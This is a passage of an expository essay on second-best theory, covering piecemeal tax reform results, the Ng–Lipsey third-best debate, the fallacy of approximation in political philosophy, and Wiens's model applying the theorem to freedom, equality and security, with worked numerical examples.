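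Later research on oil examines the other half of Buchanan's problem, where competition arrives but pollution remains unpriced. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (2024), John Asker and colleagues estimated the effects of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that restricts its members' output. They concluded that the climate damage avoided by producing less oil was worth more than the economic losses from OPEC's market power, so a competitive oil market without a carbon price would have been worse than the cartel.

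### Reforms that work under stated assumptions

After 1956, economists looked for piecemeal reforms that would reliably raise welfare. Harris (1981) surveyed the first generation of this work in *The General Theory of the Second-Best After Twenty-Five Years*. Two of the best-known results concern reforms that a government can carry out without calculating the second best.

Edward Foster and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in *Price Distortion and Economic Welfare* (1970) that shrinking every distortion in the same proportion raises welfare if people buy more of each good as they get richer and some further conditions hold. Tatsuo Hatta's *A Theory of Piecemeal Policy Recommendations* (1977) supports reducing only the largest distortion, to the level of the next largest. This raises welfare if the most distorted good is a substitute for all the others, meaning that people buy more of the others when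 its price rises. Both results assume that the economy behaves as though it had a single consumer, or that the government can share out the gains.

The economy with three equally useful goods, in which value is the product xyz, satisfies these assumptions. Suppose the government taxes x at 100 percent and y at 50 percent, does not tax z, and returns the revenue to the public.

| Reform | Tax on x | Tax on y | Value |
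|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 0.0328 |
| Abolish the tax on y | 100% | 0% | 0.0320 |
| Cut the tax on x to match y | 50% | 50% | 0.0350 |
| Halve both taxes | 50% | 25% | 0.0355 |
| Abolish both taxes | 0% | 0% | 0.0370 |

Abolishing the smaller tax makes things worse because people already buy too little x, and they buy even less x when y becomes cheaper. Reducing the larger tax helps because it draws spending back from goods that people were buying too much of relative to x.

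Proportional reform also works for the polluting monopoly. Suppose the government charges half the pollution tax and splits the monopolist into two firms, each of which chooses its output in light of the other's. Output is then about 4.3, and welfare rises from 12 to about 12.3. Splitting the firm without any tax raises welfare slightly more, to about 12.4, even though full competition without a tax lowers it to 8. But the government would need to know the demand curve and the harm from pollution to work out that two firms would raise welfare and twenty would lower it. Proportional reform requires much less information, but the government must still act on both faults at once, which a competition authority with no power over taxes cannot do.

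In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971), Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees found a case in which one whole group of the ideal's conditions still holds. In the ideal economy, the government raises money through lump-sum taxes. If it has to tax goods instead, shoppers no longer pay prices equal to marginal cost, and the conditions linking what people want to what firms can make fail. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that the best policy still keeps production efficient, meaning the economy could not make more of one good without making less of another.

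A tax on flour illustrates their reasoning. If bakeries pay the tax, they will waste labor and machinery to save flour. The government could tax bread instead and let bakeries use the cheapest method. The resources saved could produce more of something people want, and the government could pass on the gain by cutting the tax on a good that everyone buys. So as long as production is inefficient, some change would benefit everyone.

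The theorem requires that the government can tax or subsidize every good and service consumers trade, that firms take prices as given, and that no pure profits escape tax. In a country with a few large flour mills and thousands of small bakeries that keep no accounts, taxing flour may be better than taxing bread. The theorem is still useful because an official can check these assumptions without estimating how every good interacts with every other.

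Where no such result applies, officials can still estimate the main side effects. *Second-Best Theory*, a survey marking sixty years of the field, describes how the economist Arnold Harberger's approach brought second-best reasoning into cost–benefit analysis. For each market that a project affects, the analyst multiplies the change in quantity by the gap between what an extra unit is worth and what it costs society, then adds the results. Suppose a cheaper subway fare adds 1,000 rides, each costing $1 more to provide than it is worth to the rider, for a loss of $1,000. If the lower fare also removes 400 car trips, each of which delayed other drivers by $4 worth of time, it saves $1,600 and is worth introducing because the net gain is $600. The calculation ignores all other markets, which is reasonable if the fare hardly affects them or if they have no large distortions.

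### Third best

Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when officials cannot estimate even the main side effects, they should follow the rules of the ideal economy. In *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best* (1977), he accepted Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem but objected that second-best rules are too complicated to be practical, given the costs of information and administration. He called the problem of choosing policy under those costs third best. His main claim concerns "informational poverty", in which officials cannot tell whether faults elsewhere make it better to depart from a first-best rule in one direction or the other.

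Suppose the first-best tax on some good is zero, but because of faults elsewhere in the economy the best tax is now either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Suppose the loss from a wrong tax is the square of its distance from the best one. Keeping the tax at zero then gives a certain loss of 1. A tax of 0.5 loses 0.25 if the best tax is 1 and 2.25 if it is −1, for an average of 1.25. Any other departure from zero also raises the expected loss, because a move in the wrong direction adds more to the loss than an equal move in the right direction removes.

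This reasoning requires the value function to be concave in the tax, so each further step away from the best tax level does more damage than the one before. The function must also measure how much better one option is than another, whereas the 1956 theorem requires only a ranking.

Ng's conclusion has been influential. Lipsey quotes a 2008 report in which Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, said that pursuing the first best while ignoring other distortions will be "close to the mark". Buchanan himself, writing with Geoffrey Brennan in 1980, preferred uniform tax rates when nobody knows which goods are substitutes. In *The Way We Teach Public Economics* (2017), Woo uses third-best theory to justify undergraduate courses that teach first-best policy and barely mention the second best.

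Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (2017), objects to Ng's starting point. Ng imagines an economy that was ideal until a fault appeared somewhere, and asks whether officials should depart from a first-best rule that they already follow. Lipsey replies that real officials have never had such an economy. They find a tax of, say, 3 already in force, and if they have no idea whether it is too high or too low, Ng's reasoning implies that they should leave it alone, whatever its level.

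Lipsey also doubts that the value function is concave throughout. Once a tax on peanuts is high enough that people stop buying them, raising it further does no more damage, whereas a function that was concave throughout would imply that a high enough tax could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. The curve must therefore flatten out somewhere, and where it is flattening, a small change in a random direction helps on average. This objection may have little practical importance, because in Lipsey's own example, with a 10 percent tax on another good, the curve stops being concave only at a tax of about 106 percent, which he admits is too high to matter much. He adds that an economy with many goods and faults could behave differently.

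Another of Lipsey's examples, in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), has more bearing on policy. It considers three goods that matter equally to consumers. If one carries an unalterable tax of 10 percent, abolishing a tax of up to 9.6 percent on another lowers welfare. If the unalterable tax is 100 percent, the same is true of abolishing a tax of up to 61 percent. Lipsey concludes that following Ng's advice can be "seriously harmful". The example shows when the advice is harmful, but not that the harm is serious. In the similar three-good economy used as a worked example of the 1956 theorem, keeping the first-best rule under distortions of these sizes reduced value by at most about 3 percent. Also, an official who knew about the other tax and how consumers respond to it would not be in informational poverty.

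Ng answered in *Theory of Third Best* (2017) that he had never meant to refute the second-best theorem, and that his rules could still guide piecemeal policy. *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey's response, quotes Ng's main replies. If ignorance justified keeping any status quo, Ng writes, economics would be no use for public policy. He adds that the case for keeping a status quo depends on what that status quo is. His example is a factory whose smoke does $N of damage per unit but which pays a smaller tax. Ng would raise the tax to $N without first studying the rest of the economy. Lipsey would tax the factory too, but denies that this is a case of informational poverty, because everyone knows that the smoke is harmful and which way the tax should move.

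In their joint *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct. They still disagree about whether Ng's main proposition applies when officials are not already following the first-best rule.

Ng and Lipsey's disagreement depends on what an official who doesn't know the best tax should expect it to be. Suppose the current tax is 3, the first-best tax is zero, and the loss is the squared distance from the best tax. If the best tax is equally likely to be 1 or −1, as Ng assumes, the expected loss is 10 from keeping the tax and 1 from abolishing it. Ng is then right that officials should adopt the first-best rule even if they are not following it now. But if the best tax is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the two expected losses are reversed. Ng centers the official's uncertainty on the first-best setting and Lipsey centers it on the status quo, and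 ignorance alone is not a reason to prefer either assumption.

Some information is usually available. Ng's starting point is more reasonable if the existing tax resulted from a lobbying campaign, because its level is then poor evidence of what the best tax would be, while Lipsey's is more reasonable if officials have adjusted the tax over many years in response to its effects. Officials may also know that most other goods sell well above marginal cost. In that case, the best price for one more good is often above marginal cost too, and neither starting point is right.

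Lipsey would rather have economists pursue narrower goals, such as finding the cheapest way to cut pollution by a given amount or the best place for a bridge to relieve traffic. They can often do this without a theory of the whole economy's welfare. But choosing the goal can bring the original problem back. If an official's only goal is to reduce pollution from the monopolist in Buchanan's problem, the tax of 3 is a success. It cuts output and harm by more than a third each, but it also lowers welfare from 12 to 9.375.

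## The fallacy of approximation in political philosophy

Political philosophers who cite Lipsey and Lancaster usually ask whether a society that cannot become fully just should adopt as many features of a just society as it can. They warn against inferring that two options are close in value because they have similar features. Hammerton and Patra follow Estlund in calling this mistake the fallacy of approximation. They think the more common name, "the problem of second best", wrongly suggests that only people looking for the second-best option can make it.

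### From markets to political ideals

Philosophers were already writing about ideals and the second best by 1983, when Avishai Margalit's essay "Ideals and Second Best" appeared in a book on the philosophy of education. Räikkä (2000) cites the essay in *The Problem of the Second Best* and observes that people often use the term "second best" loosely, for results that resemble the theorem but differ from it.

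Margalit's (2009) talk *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* gives an example of the looser idea. He says peace and justice compete, like tea and coffee, though we tend to think of them as goods that go together, like fish and chips. In his story, someone offers tea or coffee to Levi Eshkol, an Israeli prime minister with a reputation for compromising, and Eshkol answers, "Half and half." The mixture has something of both drinks and is worse than either. The comparison fits peace and justice imperfectly, because Margalit thinks a country may give up a good deal of justice for peace, which makes sense only if partial justice is still worth having.

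Goodin (1995), in *Political Ideals and Political Practice*, made the link to Lipsey and Lancaster explicit. Political ideals might be unrealistic, he wrote, because they are too abstract for ordinary people to act on or because a society cannot achieve all of them at once. In the second case, he argued, it would be naive to assume that achieving more of our ideals is better than achieving fewer. He thought this assumption was most likely to fail when people describe an ideal by its surface attributes instead of by whatever makes those attributes valuable. People usually describe political ideals this way, for example as a democracy with free markets, a welfare state and open borders.

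Goodin had in mind a society that cannot fully achieve its values. In 1996 Bruce Coram applied the theorem to institutions. He argued that if a country cannot copy one part of a model institution, it is unclear whether it should copy the other parts or build something completely different.

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit discussed the problems of ideal theory in *The Feasibility Issue* (2005). They suggested that philosophers might share economists' concern with incentive compatibility, or whether people would have reason to go along with an arrangement. For example, if citizens would not comply as Rawls assumes, principles that suit his imagined society may not suit theirs.

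According to Wiens's *Assessing Ideal Theories* (2015), philosophers now mostly apply the theorem to cases where a background assumption of the ideal fails. He thinks this is a misreading, because the theorem applies when one of the ideal's own conditions fails.

Philosophers have also overstated the theorem's conclusion. Goodin wrote in 2012 that, in Lipsey and Lancaster's version, the second-best option necessarily differs from the ideal in every respect, and he offered "not necessarily identical" as his own weaker version. Hammerton and Patra reply that Lipsey and Lancaster proved only the weaker version. They are right about the proof, but Goodin's mistake is partly excusable because Lipsey and Lancaster wrote, in an informal statement of the theorem that Wiens quotes, that a second best "is achieved only by departing from all other optimum conditions."

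Hammerton and Patra also object, more basically, that the theorem is a mathematical result that makes no reference to approximation, so nobody can use it to show that someone has committed a fallacy without first explaining what reasoning by approximation is. The two examples that philosophers cite most often illustrate the problem, since neither is a case of the theorem.

### A car and a glass of wine

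In Goodin's example, your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but none is available. You can have a new silver Toyota or a year-old black Mercedes. The Toyota meets two of your three conditions and the Mercedes meets none. But if you wanted the Rolls for its luxury, the Mercedes is probably the better choice. Goodin describes the Toyota buyer's error as "optimising on a subset of all the dimensions" that matter to the buyer.

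Suppose you give each car up to 10 points for luxury, 2 for newness and 1 for being silver. The Rolls gets 13, the Mercedes gets 8 (7 for luxury and 1 for newness) and the Toyota gets 5 (2 for luxury, 2 for newness and 1 for color). Each feature adds the same number of points whatever the car's other features are, so the buyer's problem is the same as the village council's. Counting features is a poor way to choose, but adding a desirable feature never makes a car worse.

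Lipsey and Lancaster's proof requires quantities that vary smoothly, and Hammerton and Patra point out that color isn't such a quantity. The theorem also requires a constraint that keeps two marginal rates unequal, whereas the constraint in the car example is that the dealer has run out of Rolls-Royces.

Hammerton and Patra also say the theorem does not apply when each variable adds to value separately, but the three-good economy is a counterexample.

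The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the other example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A wine drinker may like red best, white second and a blend of them least, although the blend has more in common with red wine than pure white does. In Hammerton and Patra's version, a host whose guests all prefer red has too little of it but plenty of white. The host could reason that mixing the two would bring every glass closer to the ideal.

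Suppose each guest values a glass of red wine at 10, a glass of white at 6 and a half-and-half mixture at 1. Replacing half of each glass of white with red lowers its value from 6 to 1, and replacing the other half as well raises it to 10. Because the value falls before it rises to the ideal, a host who has only enough red to replace half of each glass should not mix the wines.

The objection about color does not apply here, because the proportion of red in a glass can vary smoothly. But the theorem concerns ideals that balance several goods against each other, so when one balance is lost, the others can be kept or given up. The ideal glass contains no white, and when the red runs short there is no other balance to preserve. The shortage limits the amount of red but does not prevent two marginal rates from being equal.

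The mixture seems close to red wine if we compare the drinks by their ingredients, but not at all close if we compare them by taste. This is Goodin's point about surface attributes, and Räikkä similarly investigates how far the problem of the second best depends on how we describe the options. But the host can compare the drinks by taste only because people know what mixed wine tastes like. People may know the institutions of a political system in detail and still not know how well it would work if no country has tried it.

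### Estlund's Superset principle

Estlund gave the first systematic account of the fallacy that does not rely on the 1956 theorem, in chapter 14 of his 2019 book, which is also called *Utopophobia*. He traces the fallacy to a principle he calls Superset. One set is a proper superset of another if it contains everything in the other and something more. Let S be a set of conditions that is valuable when all of them hold, and let V(A) be the value of satisfying just the conditions in A. Superset then says:

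If A is a proper subset of B, and B is a subset of S or S itself, then V(B) > V(A).

Someone who relies on this principle reasons that one option is better than another because it meets all of the ideal's conditions that the other meets, and at least one more. The reasoning is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the conclusion is false even though the conditions have been counted correctly, Superset must be false.

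The heart patient's two pills show that Superset is false. The principle implies that taking either pill alone is better than taking neither, which is wrong for both pills. Because Superset in effect rules out all reversals, a single one is enough to refute it.

Superset still holds when each condition does some good by itself and does not interfere with the others, as with the ankle rub and the eye drops. Estlund claims only that nobody may assume it holds. His account also does not require S to be an ideal. S can be any arrangement that someone takes as a model, which Hammerton and Patra consider an improvement on earlier discussions.

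Whether Goodin's car buyer relies on Superset depends on how we list the conditions. If they are "new", "silver" and "a Rolls", the Toyota meets two and the Mercedes meets none, so Superset wrongly favors the Toyota. If we replace "a Rolls" with "luxurious", the Toyota meets the first two conditions and the Mercedes meets the third. Neither set contains the other, so Superset does not rank the cars. The first list gives the wrong ranking because it leaves out luxury, on which the two cars differ.

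### Three objections to Estlund's account

Hammerton and Patra object that Estlund's account ignores differences of degree. If the ideal is to put $1,000 into a retirement fund, someone might reason that $900 is better than $500 because it is closer. This is reasoning by approximation, and it can be mistaken, but saving $900 doesn't meet more of the ideal's conditions, because the ideal has only one condition and neither amount meets it.

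Estlund could answer by breaking the amount into separate conditions, such as saving at least $100, at least $200 and so on up to $1,000. Saving $900 would then meet nine conditions and saving $500 only five, and Superset would apply. Hammerton and Patra say any such description would be contrived. It does seem an odd way to describe a saver's thinking, but it covers the case.

They also object that the account leaves out similarity. To approximate something is to resemble it, and listing which conditions an option meets may not settle how much it resembles the ideal. Later in the paper they give the example of an ideal salad of walnuts, Italian dressing, radicchio and ricotta. One salad has the first three ingredients and no cheese. Another has the walnuts and the dressing but substitutes Belgian endive for the radicchio and cottage cheese for the ricotta. According to Superset, the first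 salad is better, because it meets every condition the second meets and one more. But most cooks would say that the second tastes more like the ideal.

Hammerton and Patra raise the salad as a difficulty for their own theory. They solve it by describing the ideal by its tastes and textures instead of its ingredients, so that cottage cheese counts as a near match for ricotta. Estlund could do much the same, at least using his ladder of conditions. The example is therefore better evidence that the description of the ideal matters than that Estlund's principle is the wrong one.

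Their remaining objection, which is more serious, is that Estlund treats reasoning by approximation as an attempt at proof, so that a single exception to the principle ruins the argument. But many people who reason by approximation know that the principle has exceptions. For example, someone who wants to quit drinking may be told to attend Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, avoid friends who drink and get rid of a whisky collection. If the nearest meeting is too far away, it is sensible to do the other two, and the person needs to believe only that they will probably help.

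Estlund could restrict Superset to areas where it holds. Hammerton and Patra reply that a single exception would still make the restricted principle false, even if it was right in nearly every case. They add that anyone who knew it had no exceptions would usually know enough about the area to judge the options directly. Räikkä had already used a similar thought in 2014 to suggest that it is usually uncharitable to read people as reasoning by approximation. Hammerton and Patra think the charitable reading is that such people are arguing from probability.

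This objection shows that Estlund's account is incomplete, but his warning still holds. Even someone who says only "this is closer to the ideal, so it is probably better" needs to give a reason for thinking so.

### Reasoning from resemblance, step by step

Hammerton and Patra suggest what that reason might be. They start by observing that people need resemblance to an ideal only when they do not know the value function. If gold coins are worth their weight in gold, a dealer can rank them by weighing them, without comparing them to an ideal coin. Their account is for cases where the value function is unknown, and it has four main steps.

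The reasoner first chooses the properties that seem relevant to value. For plain gold objects, weight may be enough. But Hammerton and Patra give the example of a plain gold bangle that Princess Diana wore on the night she died. A dealer who looked only at its weight would get the price badly wrong, because the bangle's history is relevant too. The reasoner can also choose the right properties but misjudge which objects have them, for instance by mistaking plated brass for gold.

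The next step is to compare how closely the options resemble the ideal. Applied to an ideal, Hammerton and Patra's rule is in effect that one option resembles the ideal more than another does if it has at least as much of every relevant property and more of at least one. Suppose we rate countries on whether they hold regular elections, whether they allow protest and how free their press is. If two countries both hold elections and allow protest, the one with the freer press is closer to the democratic ideal. But if one country holds elections and doesn't allow protest, another allows protest and doesn't hold elections, and their press is equally free, neither is closer.

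On this account, the Toyota buyer goes wrong at the second step. The Toyota is newer than the Mercedes and the right color, but it is not closer to the Rolls because it is less luxurious. The comparison would be sound if the alternative to the Mercedes were a silver Jaguar of the same age and greater luxury. Hammerton and Patra advise a buyer who cares most about luxury, and must choose between a Mercedes and a cheaper new car, to compare only luxury. This gives the right answer here, but the buyer must already know that luxury outweighs the other two properties. Without that knowledge, a buyer who followed the same advice could choose a rusting Rolls over a new Mercedes.

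In the third step, the reasoner turns resemblance into a ranking in one of two ways. Someone who has no ideal to compare with can rely on beliefs about how each property affects value, like the patient who lost the instructions for two bottles of pills. Or the reasoner may know which option is best without knowing why. Suppose a doctor prescribes two pills without explaining what they are for. The patient trusts that taking both is best, believes that only the number of pills matters, and concludes that taking one is better than taking none. If these are the heart patient's pills, the conclusion is false because the number of pills is not all that matters.

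The last step is to infer that the options rank in the same order by value as by resemblance to the ideal. Hammerton and Patra use α for the probability that the two orders match. When gold coins are ranked by weight, α is 1. For ordinary gold jewelry it is lower but still fairly high, because a heavier piece usually costs more, though fine work can make a light piece expensive. For a group that includes an 1837 sovereign, an intricate modern necklace and Princess Diana's bangle, α is so low that nobody would think of using weight to rank their values.

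This account explains why some arguments from resemblance are good and others absurd, and it shows where to look for the mistake in a bad one. But it is closer to Estlund's than the paper suggests. An option counts as more like the ideal only if it matches the ideal at least as well in every relevant property, which is roughly Superset's test with degrees added. The account therefore can't rank options when each does better on a different property, as happens in most political choices.

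The rule also has a flaw when it compares imperfect options with each other. Suppose three countries all have elections and protest, but score 9, 5 and 4 for press freedom. Hammerton and Patra say that the middle country resembles the top one more than the bottom one only if its score is closer to the top score. Here it is 4 points from the top and 1 point from the bottom. Yet under their formal rule the middle country is still more like the top one, because both have a freer press than the bottom one. The conflict disappears if we ask only which country is closer to the ideal.

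Estimating α is a harder problem for political uses of the account. A jeweler can learn from thousands of sales how well weight predicts price. Political reformers have far fewer societies to learn from, and people disagree about how just each one is.

### Omissions, interactions and thresholds

An arrangement's resemblance to an ideal can be a misleading guide to its value for three reasons, each with a different remedy: the description of the ideal may omit something, the ideal's conditions may interact, or value may depend on reaching a threshold.

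Goodin's car example is a case of omission, at least when the buyer's list includes the car's make but not its luxury. Adding luxury to the list with its proper weight removes the mistake. Hammerton and Patra find it hard to see how a buyer who cares about luxury could forget it, which is fair for cars. Such an oversight is more plausible for a political reformer, who may admire another country's laws without noticing the customs that make them work.

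The heart patient's problem is that the two pills interact. Adding items to the list would not help, because the patient already knows about both pills. Goodin's main example of interaction in public policy is education, health and employment. Educated people tend to make healthier choices and find better jobs, and healthy people are more able to keep a job. He concludes that governments should plan these policies together.

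That may be good advice, but these interactions are helpful and do not produce reversals. Suppose education alone is worth 3, a jobs program alone is worth 2, and the two together are worth 8 because each makes the other more effective. A government that can afford only one still gains from it, though less than it might expect. A reversal requires a condition that does harm when another is missing, so Estlund locates the danger in strongly negative interactions.

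One condition can also interfere directly with another. Goodin cites Roy Pateman's account of the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, whose fighters travelled without a change of clothes because villagers would swap clean clothes for their dirty ones. Pateman remarks that the villagers could be expected to do this happily only as long as they did not own many clothes. If he is right, greater prosperity might have weakened their fraternity. Whether that would have been worse overall depends on how much each is worth, so the case shows a conflict between two ideals but not necessarily a reversal.

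A threshold can make approximation a mistake even when there is only one quantity, and so no interaction. In Hammerton and Patra's retirement case, a financial adviser recommends putting an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will match it. The saver has only $900 and pays that in because it is close to $1,000. Whether this is wise depends on whether the government matches every dollar up to $1,000 or pays a single sum of $1,000 only to people who contribute at least that much.

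Suppose a dollar in the fund is worth only 90 cents to the saver, who cannot withdraw it for decades. The table shows the saver's gain or loss under each rule.

| Contribution | Every dollar matched | Match starts at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $500 | +$400 | −$50 |
| $900 | +$720 | −$90 |
| $1,000 | +$800 | +$800 |

Under the first rule, the saver should get as close to $1,000 as possible. Under the second, each extra dollar makes things worse until the last one, so a saver who cannot reach $1,000 should contribute nothing. The ideal and the adviser's recommendation are the same under both rules, so a saver with only $900 cannot work out what to do from the ideal alone.

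Coram called the assumption that similar starting conditions lead to similar results the "fallacy of continuity", and he saw the theory of second best as a reason to reject it. Wiens agrees that this is a fallacy but denies that it has anything special to do with the second best, since small changes can have large effects in an ideal world too. The 1956 theorem doesn't support Coram here, because its proof assumes that value changes smoothly, which rules out a jump like the one at $1,000.

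### Dworkin's equality and Thatcher's Britain

In 2019, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave a political example involving equality of resources, a theory of justice by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin held that people should have fair shares of resources and protection against bad luck, such as a disability or a lack of marketable talent. Once they have these, they should bear the costs of their choices. Someone who decides to work less, for example, would have no claim on the earnings of someone who works more.

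Wolff warns that a government trying to apply this theory would probably apply only part of it. Making people responsible for their choices is relatively easy, since a government can do it by cutting benefits. Equalizing the circumstances in which people choose is much harder. A country that did only the easy part might end up with something like Thatcherism, the free-market program of Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister from 1979 to 1990. It would meet one more of Dworkin's conditions than before but become less just by his standards.

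Holding people responsible is fair when they have had a fair start. Without that start, it does harm, because a person born into poverty bears the consequences of circumstances that nobody chose.

Those who think ideals can guide reform can reply, with good reason, that nobody who understood Dworkin's theory would make this mistake. The theory rests on equal concern for every person and values responsibility only as an expression of that concern. Making people bear the burden of outcomes for which they are not morally responsible is the opposite of what Dworkin intended. A government that cut benefits and left unequal starting points alone would copy a surface attribute of his ideal society, much as the host copies the color of red wine.

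The reply shows that the mistake is avoidable, but Wolff is warning about what governments are likely to do. A minister may understand the theory and still pass the benefit cuts this year, leaving the costly reforms to a successor who never makes them. Wolff's example is a prediction, not a record of how Thatcherism came about, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. How much weight the warning deserves depends on whether a government that takes the easy step first can be relied on to take the hard one.

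## Whether the theorem applies to moral principles

The Dworkin example suggests that second-best problems might arise only when people describe an ideal by its institutions rather than by the values those institutions serve. The theorem would then be a warning to policymakers, and philosophers could work out principles of justice without worrying about it.

### Institutions and the values they serve

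Goodin is the usual source for this view. After conceding that second-best problems arise mainly when people describe options by surface attributes, he argued that circumstances change only the best means of attaining our fundamental values, not the values themselves. In *The Bioethics of Second Best* (2012), he makes the same point about choice in general, arguing that a person who faces new options judges them by the same standards as before. His example is a society whose ideal is to be both free and equal. Perfect equality would require stopping people from leaving large sums to their heirs, which restricts their freedom. The second best is probably to tax away inheritances above a certain sum, giving up a little of each value. The society still cares about freedom and equality as much as before, although it has settled for a different inheritance law.

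Räikkä also holds that the theorem's relevance depends on how we describe our aims. If someone thinks that civil liberties and a welfare safety net are the most effective route to social justice, he writes, it makes no difference whether we ask them to promote those two things or to promote social justice in the most effective way. But if the safety net became unaffordable, asking them to promote social justice would still make sense, while asking them to promote civil liberties and a safety net might not. People disagree, however, about which of their aims are means to others. Räikkä notes that some people value socialism for its own sake.

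According to Wiens, most political theorists, including Adam Swift, have concluded that the theorem has little bearing on which principles are correct. One reason is that the standard examples are superficial. Nobody thinks the color of a car is morally significant, so a puzzle about silver Toyotas seems to have no counterpart among values such as freedom.

The theorem does not seem to apply when only one value matters. Goodin claims that the second best must then be the option most similar to the ideal on that single criterion. This is true if more of what the criterion measures is always better, but not for the unfinished bridge, where the shorter pier was better.

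But most people have several values, and Goodin did not think all of them were immune to second-best problems. In the footnote in *Political Ideals and Political Practice* where he made his concession about surface attributes, he added that these problems "will of course arise" among bedrock values too, if those values are not independent of each other. Wiens quotes the concession without this qualification, which makes Goodin's position look simpler than it was.

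### Wiens's model

Wiens argues that the theorem applies to principles as well as institutions. He points out that Lipsey and Lancaster's proof uses no economics. Its variables can stand for amounts of anything that people have to trade off, and Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a footnote that their theory covers all maximization problems.

In his model, f measures people's freedom from government coercion, e measures how equally income and wealth are distributed, and s measures how secure people's bodies and contracts are. Each runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The value of a society is efs, so a society that completely lacks one of the three is worth nothing. The basic constraint is

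f + e²s² = 1

which means that a society gives up freedom when it increases equality or security, and gives up more for each further step.

The method used to derive the theorem gives two ratio conditions for the ideal society:

f/e = 2es² and f/s = 2e²s

Wiens's solution is e = s ≈ 0.76 and f ≈ 0.67. He then considers three kinds of obstacle to reaching this ideal.

Under one constraint that Wiens considers, society must have twice as much freedom relative to security as the ideal condition specifies, so that f/s = 4e²s. The best societies that meet this constraint have f = 0.8 and es ≈ 0.45, and they no longer satisfy the condition linking freedom to equality. Wiens concludes that society should not aim to satisfy that condition "even if nothing prevents us from doing so."

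Another obstacle is a limit on how far one value can be achieved. Wiens finds that if equality cannot exceed 0.6, freedom should stay at 0.67 while security rises to about 0.96 to compensate. The condition linking freedom to security still holds.

Alternatively, the constraint might become f + 2e²s² = 1, so that the same levels of equality and security require giving up more freedom than before. The best society then has the same freedom as the ideal, but equality and security each fall to about 0.64.

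Wiens thinks that only the constraint on a ratio leads to surprising departures from the ideal. In the ideal society, the balance between any two values reflects how much of one the society must give up to get more of the other. This still holds for every pair of values when the costs change, and for freedom and security when equality has a limit, but it holds for no pair when a ratio is constrained.

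### Checking the model

Wiens's two ratio conditions, f/e = 2es² and f/s = 2e²s, are the same condition. Multiplying both sides of the first by e, or both sides of the second by s, gives f = 2e²s². A constraint that breaks one must therefore break the other, so society could not satisfy the condition linking freedom to equality while violating the other condition.

The two conditions coincide because equality and security appear in the model only as a product. If we write p for es, the value is pf and the constraint is f + p² = 1. A model with two variables has only one ratio condition, so when a constraint rules it out, there is no other condition to keep or give up. The equations f = 4p² and f + p² = 1 also determine both f and p regardless of what makes a society valuable, so there is nothing left to optimize.

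| Case in Wiens's model | f | es | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.385 |
| Ratio of freedom to security constrained | 0.800 | 0.447 | 0.358 |
| Equality limited to 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.385 |
| Higher costs | 0.667 | 0.408 | 0.272 |

The table also shows that limiting equality to 0.6 does not reduce value. The ideal requires only that es be about 0.577, so many societies are ideal, including one with e = s ≈ 0.76 and one with e = 0.6 and s ≈ 0.96. The condition linking freedom to equality still holds in the society Wiens recommends, where f/e and 2es² are both about 1.11, although he says the limit breaks it. A limit on equality reduces value only when it falls below 0.577, because security cannot rise above 1 to compensate.

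These problems defeat Wiens's illustration. They do not affect the general theorem or his claim that its variables can stand for values, and a small change to his constraint produces an example that works. Let the value still be efs, but let the constraint be

f + e² + s² = 1

so that equality and security each have their own cost in freedom. The ratio conditions are now f = 2e² and f = 2s², which are different conditions, and the ideal society has 0.5 of each value.

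Suppose one party in a parliament will vote for more police powers only in exchange for new liberties, and the resulting bargain keeps f at 4s² instead of 2s². Parliament can still satisfy f = 2e².

| Case in the revised model | e | f | s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.1250 |
| Second best when f = 4s² | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.387 | 0.1162 |
| Keeping f = 2e² | 0.535 | 0.571 | 0.378 | 0.1154 |
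| Equality limited to 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.1185 |

Parliament should give up the condition f = 2e², even though it is attainable. Under the bargain, more freedom also brings more security, while more equality brings nothing else, so it is worth accepting a little less equality than the condition implies. Keeping the condition would lose less than 1 percent of the value of the second best.

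The last row supports what Wiens says about limits on levels. Limiting equality to 0.4 now reduces value and breaks the condition linking freedom to equality, but f = 2s² still holds. So his distinction between kinds of obstacle is sounder than the example he used to introduce it. He overstates how widely constraining a ratio disrupts the conditions. In a model with three values, the constraint affects every pair, but with a fourth value some conditions could still hold, as y = w did in the economy with four goods.

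The distinction also makes the theorem less threatening to moral principles than it first appears. Limits on levels and changes in costs are common in politics. A poor country can afford only so many schools, and a war makes security more expensive. It is harder to think of something that would hold two moral values in the wrong proportion while leaving their amounts free to vary. Monopoly pricing does this to goods in an economy, but Wiens stipulates his constraint on freedom and security, and the parliamentary bargain is also a made-up example.

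### What counts as a principle

In all these examples, the value function stays the same. Freedom, equality and security matter as much in the second-best society as in the ideal one, and only the recommended balance between them changes. Goodin could therefore accept every row of both tables and still say that our fundamental values do not depend on circumstances.

Wiens largely agrees. He describes his level and ratio conditions as intermediate principles. They are more abstract than laws and policies, since they do not mention any institution, but less abstract than what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called fundamental principles, which state how to weigh one value against another. Wiens leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for fundamental principles. Such a theorem would have to treat the choice of those principles as a problem of maximizing some further standard.

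The disagreement is partly about what "principle" means. If a philosopher derives a rule about the proper balance of freedom and equality by asking what the best society would be, the rule can fail when that society cannot be achieved. This adds something substantive to Goodin's view, because such a rule sounds like a timeless moral claim and may be the main thing a theory of justice offers.

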